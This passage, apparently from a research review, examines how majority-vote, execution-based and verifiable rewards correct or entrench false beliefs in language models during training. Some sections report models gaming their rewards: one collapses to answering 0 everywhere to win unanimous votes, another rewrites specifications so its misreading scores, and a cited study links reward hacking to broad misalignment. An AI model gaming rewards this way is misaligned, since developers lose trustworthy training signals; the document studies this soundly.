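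Liu concludes that models share few errors in mathematics and more in science. The evidence for this is mixed. Models are more likely to give the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, and on a set of olympiad mathematics problems the rate of shared errors was 4%, higher than in science. The panel's majority also got only 37% of the science questions right, which is surprisingly low for models this strong and may mean the set-up was faulty.

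### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Majority-vote training uses the model as its own judge. The model answers each question several times, and the training treats its most common answer as correct. This works surprisingly well in mathematics, given that one would expect it to reinforce the model's usual mistakes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites two sets of earlier experiments in which the method recovered, on average, just over 80% of the gain from training on true answers.

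They argue that a wrong label does little damage because all questions share one set of weights. In each training step, the model answers a batch of questions, and the optimiser combines the weight changes computed from each question, called gradients, into one update. With 64 to 128 questions in the batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions' gradients accounted for the rest. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions for which the model also produced some right answers. The update based on the majority vote still raised the model's expected score, measured against the correct answers, on 82% of those questions.

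To find out when this breaks down, Wilson and colleagues split the update from the majority vote, $G_{\text{vote}}$, into a part along the update from the true key, $G_{\text{key}}$, and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage. If it is 0.1, the vote delivers 90% of the step that the key would have produced, much as if the developers had lowered the learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which pushes the model somewhere the key would not. If $R_\perp$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{key}}$, then the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

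$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{key}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R_\perp^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means the vote's update has no component in the direction of the key's update.

### Why scattered errors cancel

The size of the misdirection depends on how closely the errors align. If $B$ error vectors have a typical length $s$ and an average pairwise alignment $\rho$, the squared length of their sum is $Bs^2(1+(B-1)\rho)$. The length of the sum grows only with $\sqrt{B}$ when the errors point in unrelated directions ($\rho = 0$), but in large batches it grows in proportion to $B$ when they share a direction ($\rho > 0$).

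Wilson and colleagues apply this rule to the gradients from the true key, with length $s_g$ and alignment $\rho_g$, and to the errors on the fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions whose majority answer is wrong. For the part of each error at right angles to the key's update, the length is $s_e$ and the alignment is $\rho_e$. Dividing one sum by the other gives

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

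If the errors are scattered, so that $\rho_e = 0$, the misdirection vanishes as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they share a direction, it approaches a floor that no batch size removes:

$$R_\perp \to \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

For example, suppose a fifth of the majority answers are wrong, errors and true gradients have the same length, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. With scattered errors, the misdirection is 0.18 in a batch of 256 questions and 0.03 in a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the true gradients, it is 0.26 in the smaller batch and 0.20 in the larger one, and increasing the batch size further would not lower it.

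In measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base, the true gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For this model and these mathematics problems, the errors of the majority vote were scattered, with an alignment of at most 0.0004, about the same as under a purely random reward.

### Random and shared label errors

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted true labels in two ways and compared the resulting updates. They computed all the updates from the same set of answers, which came from the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they reversed rewards at random. In the other they reversed a similar share using a rule applied to every question, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right.

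Any finite batch gives a noisy update. Even two updates from the true key, computed on separate halves of the questions, had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues divided out this noise to estimate the cosine for a very large batch. The estimates can be slightly above 1 by chance.

| Reward | Share of rewards wrong | Cosine with the true key |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals | 20% | 1.01 |
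| Reversals by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Reversals by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Reversals by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | not defined | 0.98 |

Random reversals shorten the expected update without changing its direction. If each reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Group-relative training subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. At a 20% error rate, the expected update is 60% as long.

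The shared rule did far more harm at the same error rate. At 31%, the cosine was negative, which can only happen if $\beta$ exceeds 1. Besides misdirecting the step, the errors had cancelled all of its movement towards the truth and begun to reverse it.

The learned reward model was a Llama-based GRM, from the series in which Christian and colleagues found a persistent bias. Its update fell slightly but measurably short of the true key's direction (95% interval 0.974 to 0.991). Its errors were at least as aligned across questions as the length rule's, so they must have been smaller or less opposed to the truth. A reward model can therefore have a shared bias without ruining the update, at least in mathematics.

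Majority voting matched the true key's direction on all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested, with cosines between 0.997 and 1.013. They predict that true keys will have a larger advantage where errors recur across many questions, as with widely held misconceptions, but they did not test this. Their shared rule concerned answer length rather than a belief about the world. The school rule for rounding would be a good test because Chauhan and colleagues' model mostly followed it on diagnostic items. A majority vote would therefore usually reward the rule, and the resulting errors would probably point in similar directions.

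A cosine near 1 also describes only the whole update, so training could strengthen a misconception that affects a few questions in a large and varied batch while the model improves overall. Even in the batch where the model's answers moved towards the truth on most questions whose majority answer was wrong, they did not on 18% of them.

### What the true key still added

Updates that agree at each step can still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with the majority vote as the answer key and once with the true key. After 20 steps, they tested both models on MATH-500, giving each 64 attempts per problem. The most common answer was correct on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on the true key.

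The gap was much smaller for single answers, where accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and by 26.2 with the key. Training on votes therefore mostly made the model give its usual answer more reliably, though it also corrected some wrong majority answers. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems, which were not part of the training run. After training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

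Larger batches do not seem to solve the problem. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap at step 10, although that gap was small and uncertain. The gap may come from errors that build up over time. Across nine steps, the vote's errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but much more slowly than the true signal. The training results also come from one model in a family that, as Wilson and colleagues note, can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

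### Self-training over longer runs

Other experiments ran longer and had worse results. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models for two passes through about 17,000 mathematics problems. With majority-vote labels, performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. Before the fall, the labels became less and less accurate, which suggests that the model was learning its own mistakes and repeating them in the next round of votes. Performance stayed stable when the researchers excluded the questions with wrong labels, so those labels were evidently the main cause of the fall. On average over six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 14.7% before training, 32.0% when trained on its own labels and 41.1% when trained on the correct answers.

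The two sets of results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues used 64 questions per step, a quarter as many as Wilson and colleagues used in their main run, so scattered errors had less chance to cancel. Their runs also lasted more than 500 steps and repeated the same questions, which Wilson and colleagues expect would let errors accumulate. Neither team varied batch size and training length together to see which matters more.

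Collapse can also have little to do with false beliefs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote training on a hard set of mathematics problems at first kept pace with training on true answers. After about 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall with majority-vote training but continued to improve with true answers. The majority-vote model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which guarantees a unanimous vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, a model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

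The model did not inherit the belief that every answer is 0, so this kind of collapse shows a weakness in the reward, not the persistence of an inherited error. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid it by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward they tested that was based on the model's own answers or confidence (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched the correctness of its answers. Training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

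A limited supply of true answers can prevent much of the damage if developers choose carefully which questions to use them on. When Wang and colleagues replaced a random 20% of the vote's labels with true ones, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 32.2%, almost the same as with no true labels. They then trained a small classifier to predict which votes were wrong and would mislead the model most, used true labels for those, and dropped other doubtful questions. With true labels still limited to 20%, the score rose to 37.1%, closing more than half of the gap to training on true labels alone.

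## How an execution result corrects a false belief, and when it fails to

Running a program shows what it prints, whatever the programmer expected. Chauhan and colleagues, who used rounding questions to distinguish a false belief from random slips, trained the same small model on the results of executed code and tracked several false beliefs during training. Most studies of outcome training report only average accuracy, which can rise even if a particular false belief remains.

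The experiment compares different sources of answer keys. No version used preference training, so the results can show when an execution result corrects a false belief, but not whether raters would also have corrected it.

### The training loop

One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes the tasks, solves them and then trains on its own solutions. Each round has five steps:

1. The model receives 3,000 requests for tasks, about 30% of them on topics related to the beliefs under study. For each request it writes a short Python program that prints one line. The researchers keep the programs that run properly.
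2. Each program gets an answer key. In the main version, the key is whatever the program prints.
3. The model reads each program and predicts its output eight times, with some brief reasoning.
4. A filter keeps the tasks on which one to seven of the eight predictions match the key.
5. The model trains on up to two matching solutions per task, and the next round begins.

This is filtered fine-tuning, not full reinforcement learning. The model learns to imitate its successes, but nothing makes its failures less likely, whereas group-relative training (GRPO) would. As with the filter, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because their advantages are zero.

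The researchers had good reason to choose prediction over writing code, because a model that writes code can call Python's round() and get the right result even if it still has the false belief that 54.5 rounds to 55.

### Following one task through the loop

Four quantities describe each task $t$: its true output $y^*(t)$, the answer $b(t)$ that someone with the false belief would expect, the key $\kappa(t)$, and the number $h(t)$ of the model's eight predictions that agree with the key. A task can directly correct the belief only if it meets three conditions:

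- It touches the belief, meaning that the belief gives a wrong answer: $b(t) \neq y^*(t)$.
- The key contradicts the belief and gives the truth: $\kappa(t) = y^*(t)$.
- The model sometimes gives the right answer, but not always: $1 \le h(t) \le 7$.

Suppose the model writes a program that prints round(54.5). The correct output is 54, but the school rule gives 55, so running the program tests the model's belief. Running a program that prints round(55.5) would not test it, because the correct rule and the school rule both give 56.

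The computer then runs the program and gets 54, which contradicts the belief. If the researchers had used the model's own guess as the answer key, that key might well have been 55, and the filter would have selected false solutions for training.

Finally, the model makes its eight predictions. If three of them are 54, the task passes the filter and the model trains on two of those three solutions. If all eight are 55, the filter drops the task, so the correct key has no effect on training.

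If each prediction is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of passing the filter is

$$P(1 \le h \le 7) = 1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

The model gave the school answer on 61% of samples, so $p$ was at most 39% on average. A task with $p$ at 39% would pass 98% of the time. With $p$ at 1% it would pass about 8% of the time, and at 0.1%, less than 1% of the time. Tasks pass less often than the average $p$ suggests because the model is nearly certain of the school answer on some of them. In the first round, 33 of the 60 tasks that touched the rounding belief passed.

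Training can also change a belief without including any task that involves it, because training on one question changes the answers to others, as Wilson and colleagues found in mathematics. Chauhan and colleagues therefore included a control trained on executed programs, but without any task that involved the beliefs.

### Errors about Python that the model already had

Two of the false beliefs were already in the base model. One was the school rule for rounding. The other was that Python's // operator drops the fraction when dividing negative numbers, so that −7 // 2 gives −3. Python actually rounds down, which gives −4. A similar mistake affects the remainder operator, %.

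The rounding error may come from programming text as well as from school. Older versions of Python rounded halves away from zero, so round(2.5) gave 3, but it now gives 2, according to the Python documentation's *What's New In Python 3.0*. In tests from a discussion among Python's developers, *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, C++, Java, Go and Rust all give 3. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) suggests that models may carry one language's rounding rule into another. Nobody has traced this model's error to its source.

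The table shows how often the model gave the false belief's answer on diagnostic items after three rounds, in two runs of each version.

| Source of the answer key | Rounding belief | Division belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% / 62% | 41% / 42% |
| Output of the executed program | 4% / 4% | 10% / 6% |
| Model's guess, kept only if execution agrees | 16% / 19% | 5% / 17% |
| Model's guess, unchecked | 67% / 42% | 36% / 23% |
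| Control: executed programs that do not touch the beliefs | 37% / 56% | 33% / 39% |

Execution keys nearly eliminated the rounding belief on these items in both runs. In one run, the belief also fell in the control, from 61% to 37%, without any corrective tasks. Execution keys still did far better than the control for both beliefs.

Unchecked guesses did less harm than one might expect. On the 60 rounding tasks in the first round, the model guessed correctly 22 times, followed the school rule 14 times and made some other error 24 times. An answer key made from such guesses contains some correct answers, some that repeat the false belief, and a lot of noise.

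As training went on, the model wrote fewer tasks that involved the false beliefs, so it received fewer corrections. The number of these tasks per round fell from 60 to 20 for rounding and from 128 to 24 for division in one run. A third false belief, which the researchers had not targeted, became more common in every version, rising from 14% of samples to between 19% and 38%. This was the belief that int("3.0") turns the text "3.0" into a whole number, when Python reports an error.

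To correct a false belief, execution also needs a program that gives the same output every time. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, used full GRPO in a similar loop, where a model wrote Python programs and predicted what they print. When they admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice to the training pool, accuracy rose from about 14% to 71%. When they admitted every program, accuracy fell to 0.2%, although execution still supplied the reward, because the pool had filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering.

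With the check in place, rewarding agreement among the model's own answers worked almost as well as execution, reaching 67%. That fits the results on majority voting in mathematics. However, Pu and colleagues reported averages and did not track individual beliefs, so we cannot tell which misconceptions survived.

### When the key repeats the misreading

Executing a program shows what it does, but not what it was meant to do. To study errors of meaning, Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned the model to misread "at most $n$" as "less than $n$". They made the error strong in one copy of the model and weaker in another. The first copy gave the wrong reading on 92% of diagnostic samples, and the second on 75%.

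In this part of the experiment, the model wrote a one-sentence specification, such as "count the prices that are at most the limit", and a program to carry it out. When it later solved the task, it saw only the specification and the inputs. If the prices are 4, 9, 16 and 17 and the limit is 16, the correct count is three, but a model that misreads "at most" as "less than" gets two. If the program also uses "less than", it prints two as well, so running it confirms the wrong answer.

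The model's programs did this. In the first round of the strongly planted version, the key matched the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check, so these were shared errors. In another version, the model as it was before the planting wrote the program that produced the key. The table shows the share of true answers on diagnostic items after three rounds.

| Run | Before training | Key from the model's own program | Key from the original model's program | Control |
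|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 2% |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 28% | 2% |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 23% | 4% |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 29% | 4% |

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own programs were almost certain to fail, because the planting had taught the model to write them with the wrong comparison. A different program for the same specification could correct the error in every run, which is the more informative result. The first run reached 88% after six rounds.

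The original model was an unusually good choice to write the answer key because the researchers knew it mostly lacked the error. Developers have no such copy of the model when an error comes from pretraining, so they would have to use another model or a person, either of which may have the same misconception, as happens with real test suites. For another planted belief, even the original model's programs contained the same error in 5–34% of tasks.

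The researchers counted true answers as well as false beliefs, which matters because a false belief can become less frequent without being corrected. In the weakly planted controls, the misreading fell from 75% of samples to 61% and 71%, but the share of true answers did not rise because the model made other mistakes instead.

### When the model almost never gives the right answer

The other planted belief was that positions in phrases such as "the second smallest" are counted from zero, as programmers often count them. For the list 3, 5, 8, the planted model therefore answered 8 instead of 5. It made this kind of error on 99–100% of samples.

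In the first round of one run with a strongly planted false belief, the original model's program gave the right key on 395 of 428 tasks, but only one task passed the filter. Over six rounds, 73 tasks passed, and the belief fell only from 100% to 96%, because the model almost never produced a solution that the filter could select.

In another six-round run, the false belief began to weaken in the fourth round and fell to 61%, with true answers at 33%. When it first weakened, only eight tasks about positions had entered training, and two of those had the wrong key. After that, many more tasks passed, up to 133 in a round. A twin run, which differed only in how the filter treated some of the "at most" tasks, still had the belief at 98% after four rounds. The researchers do not know why the belief weakened in one run but not the other.

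The "at most" belief also changed faster as training went on. In the fastest run, the number of tasks that passed grew from 9 in the first round to 38, 76 and then 114. That run had started with the fewest passing tasks, so early counts were a poor predictor of how quickly a belief would change.

Longer training gives rare right answers more chances to appear. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted mistakes, such as a wrong operation or an invented number, into worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned the small model OLMo-2-1B on these solutions. They then trained it with full GRPO on the correct answers. They tried 361 combinations of error type, position and frequency, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

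Average accuracy was 13.8% after fine-tuning on solutions that all contained mistakes, compared with 43.6% after fine-tuning on correct solutions. GRPO then brought every combination to within two percentage points of the 60.7% it reached after fine-tuning on correct solutions, including one that had left the model with almost no right answers. This is consistent with the barrier because each GRPO run sampled at least 320,000 answers. If one in 5,000 is right, the model still has 64 right answers to learn from, and each one makes the next more likely.

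The recovery is weaker evidence about false beliefs, because the inserted mistakes varied from problem to problem and so damaged a skill without teaching one consistent misconception. The most damaging version kept the working correct and changed only the final answer, damage that may be easy to undo. Fine-tuning also seems to have mattered mainly for the format of the answers. After fine-tuning on eight tiny examples with wrong sums, GRPO reached 69.3%, higher than after fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions. Without any fine-tuning, it reached only 35%. These two experiments do not settle the larger dispute over whether outcome training can find answers that a base model practically never gives.

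### Replacement rules

The longest "at most" run produced 88% true answers on diagnostic items, but the model got worse on neighbour items. These are lists that do not contain the limit, so "at most" and "less than" give the same count. The model got 37 of 50 neighbour items right before this training and only 23 after six rounds.

For the prices 4, 9, 13 and 17, again with a limit of 16, the right count is three, and the old misreading also gives three. After training, the model often answered four because it also counted 17. Chauhan and colleagues call this a replacement rule, meaning a new wrong rule that fixes the old mistakes but fails where the old belief happened to be right.

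After three rounds, between 18% and 38% of the answers on neighbour items were too high, depending on the run. With the other two keys, the share never exceeded 7%. The model never overcounted when no price exceeded the limit, so it was not simply adding one to every count. By the end of the longest run, it overcounted in 86% of samples when the next price was exactly one above the limit, and in 35% when the next price was two above.

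New rules also replaced the two natural beliefs, though less consistently. Dividing −90 by 9 leaves no remainder, but after training on execution keys the model often answered 9. It had apparently learned to add the divisor whenever the signs differ, which is right only if there is a remainder. In the first run, accuracy on such exact divisions fell from 63% to 49% with execution keys, while it rose to 80% in the control. But in the second run the control did no better than the execution keys (55% and 57%), so corrective tasks cannot be the only source of this error.

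The false rounding belief fell to 4% in both runs, but only one run was clearly more accurate than its control. The other started to round 55.5 down to 55, as if halves always went towards zero, on 22% of samples, up from 6%. On a set of halves split evenly between diagnostic and neighbour items, it scored 88%, the same as its control. The run that showed no such rule scored 96%, against 78% for its control.

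### Where the new rule may have come from

The simplest explanation is that almost all the corrective tasks used lists that contained the limit. Across all the runs with keys from the original model, only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks used a list without it. Nearly every correction therefore taught the model to count one more element, the one equal to the limit. The rule "count up to the nearest value at or above the limit" fits those tasks as well as the correct rule does. With the prices 4, 9, 16 and 17 and a limit of 16, both rules give three.

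Rounding has the same problem. Whenever the school rule fails on a half, the true answer is closer to zero, so the rule "round halves towards zero" fits every correction. But one-sided tasks do not always produce a replacement rule. The corrections for the // operator were just as one-sided, and the model still got 95–100% of the neighbour items right.

A second possible cause is bad reasoning that reached the right number. The filter checks only the final answer. For the prices 4, 9, 16 and 17, a model could list 4, 9 and 17, leave out 16, and still count three. Of 840 training solutions that the researchers could analyse, 95 listed a value above the limit and still matched the key. In 241 solutions, the model started by stating the misreading but still reached the correct count. Such reasoning was especially common among the first right answers. Before training, 13 of the strongly planted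 model's 21 right answers on diagnostic items listed a value above the limit.

The planting may also be a cause. Every example that taught the misreading had the limit in the list, so the model may have learned to stop just before the nearest value at or above the limit. The correction would then teach it to include that value, whether or not it equals the limit. This would explain the "at most" rule but not the rules for rounding and remainders, which followed beliefs that nobody had planted. Chauhan and colleagues could not separate the three causes.

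### An attempt to supply the missing cases

If one-sided tasks are the cause, adding neighbour items to the training should help. Chauhan and colleagues tried this by asking the model for lists that did not contain the limit. All 2,061 of the tasks it wrote that they could check still had the limit in the list.

Instead, the model often wrote the request into the specification. In some tasks, it wrote that the limit does not appear in the list, then supplied a list that contained it. In others, it changed the definition, for instance by adding that "the cap itself does not count". Under that definition, counting the prices below the limit is correct, so even a model without the misreading would write a program that gives the same answer as the misreading.

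The researchers noticed this only afterwards. They had assumed that a task was a neighbour item whenever the two models' programs gave the same result, and in one run they deliberately included such tasks in training. So each round rewarded the misreading on 54 to 88 tasks. After three rounds, true answers on diagnostic items reached only 14% and 10% in the two runs with these requests, compared with 58% and 28% in the ordinary runs.

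The original model did better on the same requests, leaving out the limit in 27% of the tasks the researchers could check. The planting therefore caused the complete failure, but the original model also rewrote many specifications. A script that generates the missing lists would avoid the problem, but nobody has tested whether such tasks remove the replacement rule.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an image-recognition experiment that used a more balanced mixture of corrective pictures. The network had learned to treat a marker in a picture as a sign of a car, so half of the pictures showed the marker on other objects and half showed cars without it. The same mixture did no evident damage to a network that lacked the error. In a related experiment, which also did not involve language models, more data did not correct a wrong judgement unless the data directly contradicted it. This supports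 the condition that a task can correct a belief only if it involves that belief.

### From planted errors to inherited ones

A planted belief may be shallower than one from pretraining. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents to a model's training text that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) as acceptable, then trained the model with reinforcement learning in environments it could exploit. The model described reward hacking favourably, as intended. But once it learned to reward hack, it became broadly misaligned, as can also happen in models trained without such documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations but do not easily override existing ones, at least at the scales they tested.

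In the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues, the inherited errors about Python fell quickly, while the planted error about positions barely changed in most runs. This is the opposite of what we might expect if planted errors are shallow and so easier to correct. How often the model already gave the right answer seems to have mattered more than where the error came from, although the two kinds of belief also differed in their tasks and keys.

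These results all come from one model with 4 billion parameters. Most versions ran twice, for three rounds each time. The two runs with strongly planted beliefs started from the same model but ended at 58% and 28%, so the direction of the main effects is more reliable than their size. The beliefs also concern small technical points that a computer can check instantly, unlike most popular misconceptions.

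### Reading about a failure instead of training on it

A model can also receive an execution result without being trained on it. When an AI agent makes a tool call that fails, the software around it usually adds the call and the error message to the model's context and lets it try again. The model's weights stay the same, so any correction lasts only as long as the error message remains in the context.

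GRPO changes the weights instead. As long as some attempts succeed, it makes the failed call less likely next time, even if nothing in the context mentions the failure.

For very small models, reading about the failure can have the opposite effect. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tools. For a failed call $a$, an earlier context $C$ and an error message $o$, the study measured

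$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the call. If the error message helps, the call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. It was negative on average for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. On 19% of the test items, the model's most likely output after the failure was an exact copy of the failed call, which never happened before it.

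To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that only acknowledged the call, and most of the increase remained. Across the tests, 83% of the effect came from the presence of the call's text, which the models tended to copy. In a second test, on repairing programs, real error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy it was much stronger.

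The obvious ways to stop a model from repeating failed actions worked poorly in trials where Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions on 24 tasks. Normally, 31% of its failed actions repeated an earlier failure. Deleting the failed attempt from the context raised that share to 80%, because the model always chose its most likely output and was now given the same context as before. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, though it solved more tasks. Blocking exact repeats cut the share to 8% but did not help the model solve more tasks, so avoiding a failed call did not lead it to the right one.

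Within the model families that Gumaan tested, larger models copied failed calls less. Two of the six models never copied a failed call exactly, and neither was the smallest. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that now run most agents.

Training can also improve how a model uses what it reads. *ReCode* (2025) addresses programming libraries that have changed since pretraining. A model may ignore new documentation in its prompt because it conflicts with what the model learned earlier. *ReCode* uses reinforcement learning to train the model to follow the documentation, but doesn't try to store each new fact in the model's weights, so the old belief can still return when the prompt lacks the relevant page.

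## Correct answers the model rarely or never gives

The planted belief about list positions barely changed in most runs because the model almost never produced a correct answer that training could reinforce. The same problem applies to any misconception that a model repeats nearly every time.

### How long a rare success takes to appear

If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$, and its samples are independent, a group of $n$ samples contains at least one right answer with probability $1-(1-p)^n$:

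| Chance of a right answer | 8 samples | 64 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, a group of samples with no right answer has no direct effect on the model. Long training can still find answers that almost never appear in a single group, because it samples the same question repeatedly. The last column corresponds to 125 passes with eight samples each.

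In principle, a language model gives every answer some probability above zero, so "never" usually means too rarely to matter. Failing to see a correct answer doesn't prove that the model can't produce it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that after 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/128, or about 2.3%.

Unlike an ordinary hard problem, a misconception lowers the success rate on every question it affects. A model might follow the school rounding rule so firmly that it rounds numbers like 54.5 correctly only once in a thousand attempts. With 100 such questions and eight samples each, one pass through the data would have only a 55% chance of producing at least one right answer. But progress can speed up after the first successes, as it did with the "at most" misreading.

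### Whether training only sharpens the base model

If outcome training can only reinforce what the base model already produces, it cannot correct a false belief that the base model never contradicts. Most of the evidence on whether this limit exists comes from mathematics.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy, and with $k$ in the hundreds it measures how many problems a model can solve at all. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters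 solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the correct lines of reasoning were already present in the base models, and that training made the models use some of them more often and lose others. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, did add new lines of reasoning.

Accuracy can rise while coverage falls because training can make easy problems easier and hard ones harder. Suppose a model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 2%. Its average accuracy is 26%, and with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%, accuracy rises to 45%, but pass@256, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls to about 61%.

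Later studies disagree about whether coverage falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same loss as Yue's team. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found a gain on Countdown puzzles, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) also found a gain, on school mathematics.

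| Test | Source | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@256, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Chen and colleagues | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Chen and colleagues | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% |
| Countdown | Zhou and Li | 0.1% → 28.5% | 22.8% → 38.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Bangera and Gupta | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% |

These results conflict less than they seem. On Countdown, fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers had a valid format, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format. Pass@256 also peaked at 59.6% early in training and then fell. In the school mathematics study, the first measurement came after 200 training steps, so the study has no untrained model for comparison. The gain there was about three problems out of 128.

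How long training lasts also matters. On two harder benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data. Meanwhile, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its answer and reasoning were both correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts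 $k$ up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions. Their base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it answered correctly, and to five of six of the hardest problems from a mathematics competition. Luck therefore explains little of the model's success on these problems, although the samples are small and the two teams used different tests.

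The disagreement about programming is harder to explain, because passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report that RLVR extends what models can solve in both code and mathematics. Yue and colleagues found that the models they started from overtook the trained ones in code too.

Wen and colleagues also show why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning behind it. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average reward is $p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$. Subtracting this from $\alpha$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards gives the expected advantage of sound reasoning in a large group:

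$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

This is positive whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. The gap between them is large on diagnostic items, so training favours the truth there. Neighbour items have no gap, so the reward favours neither belief.

The condition can also fail on diagnostic items. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that chooses one operation at each step of its reasoning. They prove that training makes a choice more likely only if the following ratio is above 1:

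$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model makes this choice})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{it makes another})}$$

The correct choice may lower the model's chance of success if the rest of its reasoning is poor. Suppose a model misreads "at most" as "less than" and also counts one item too many. If exactly one item equals the limit, the two mistakes cancel. Correcting only the misreading would make the answer wrong, so training would discourage the correction.

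### Gains from random rewards

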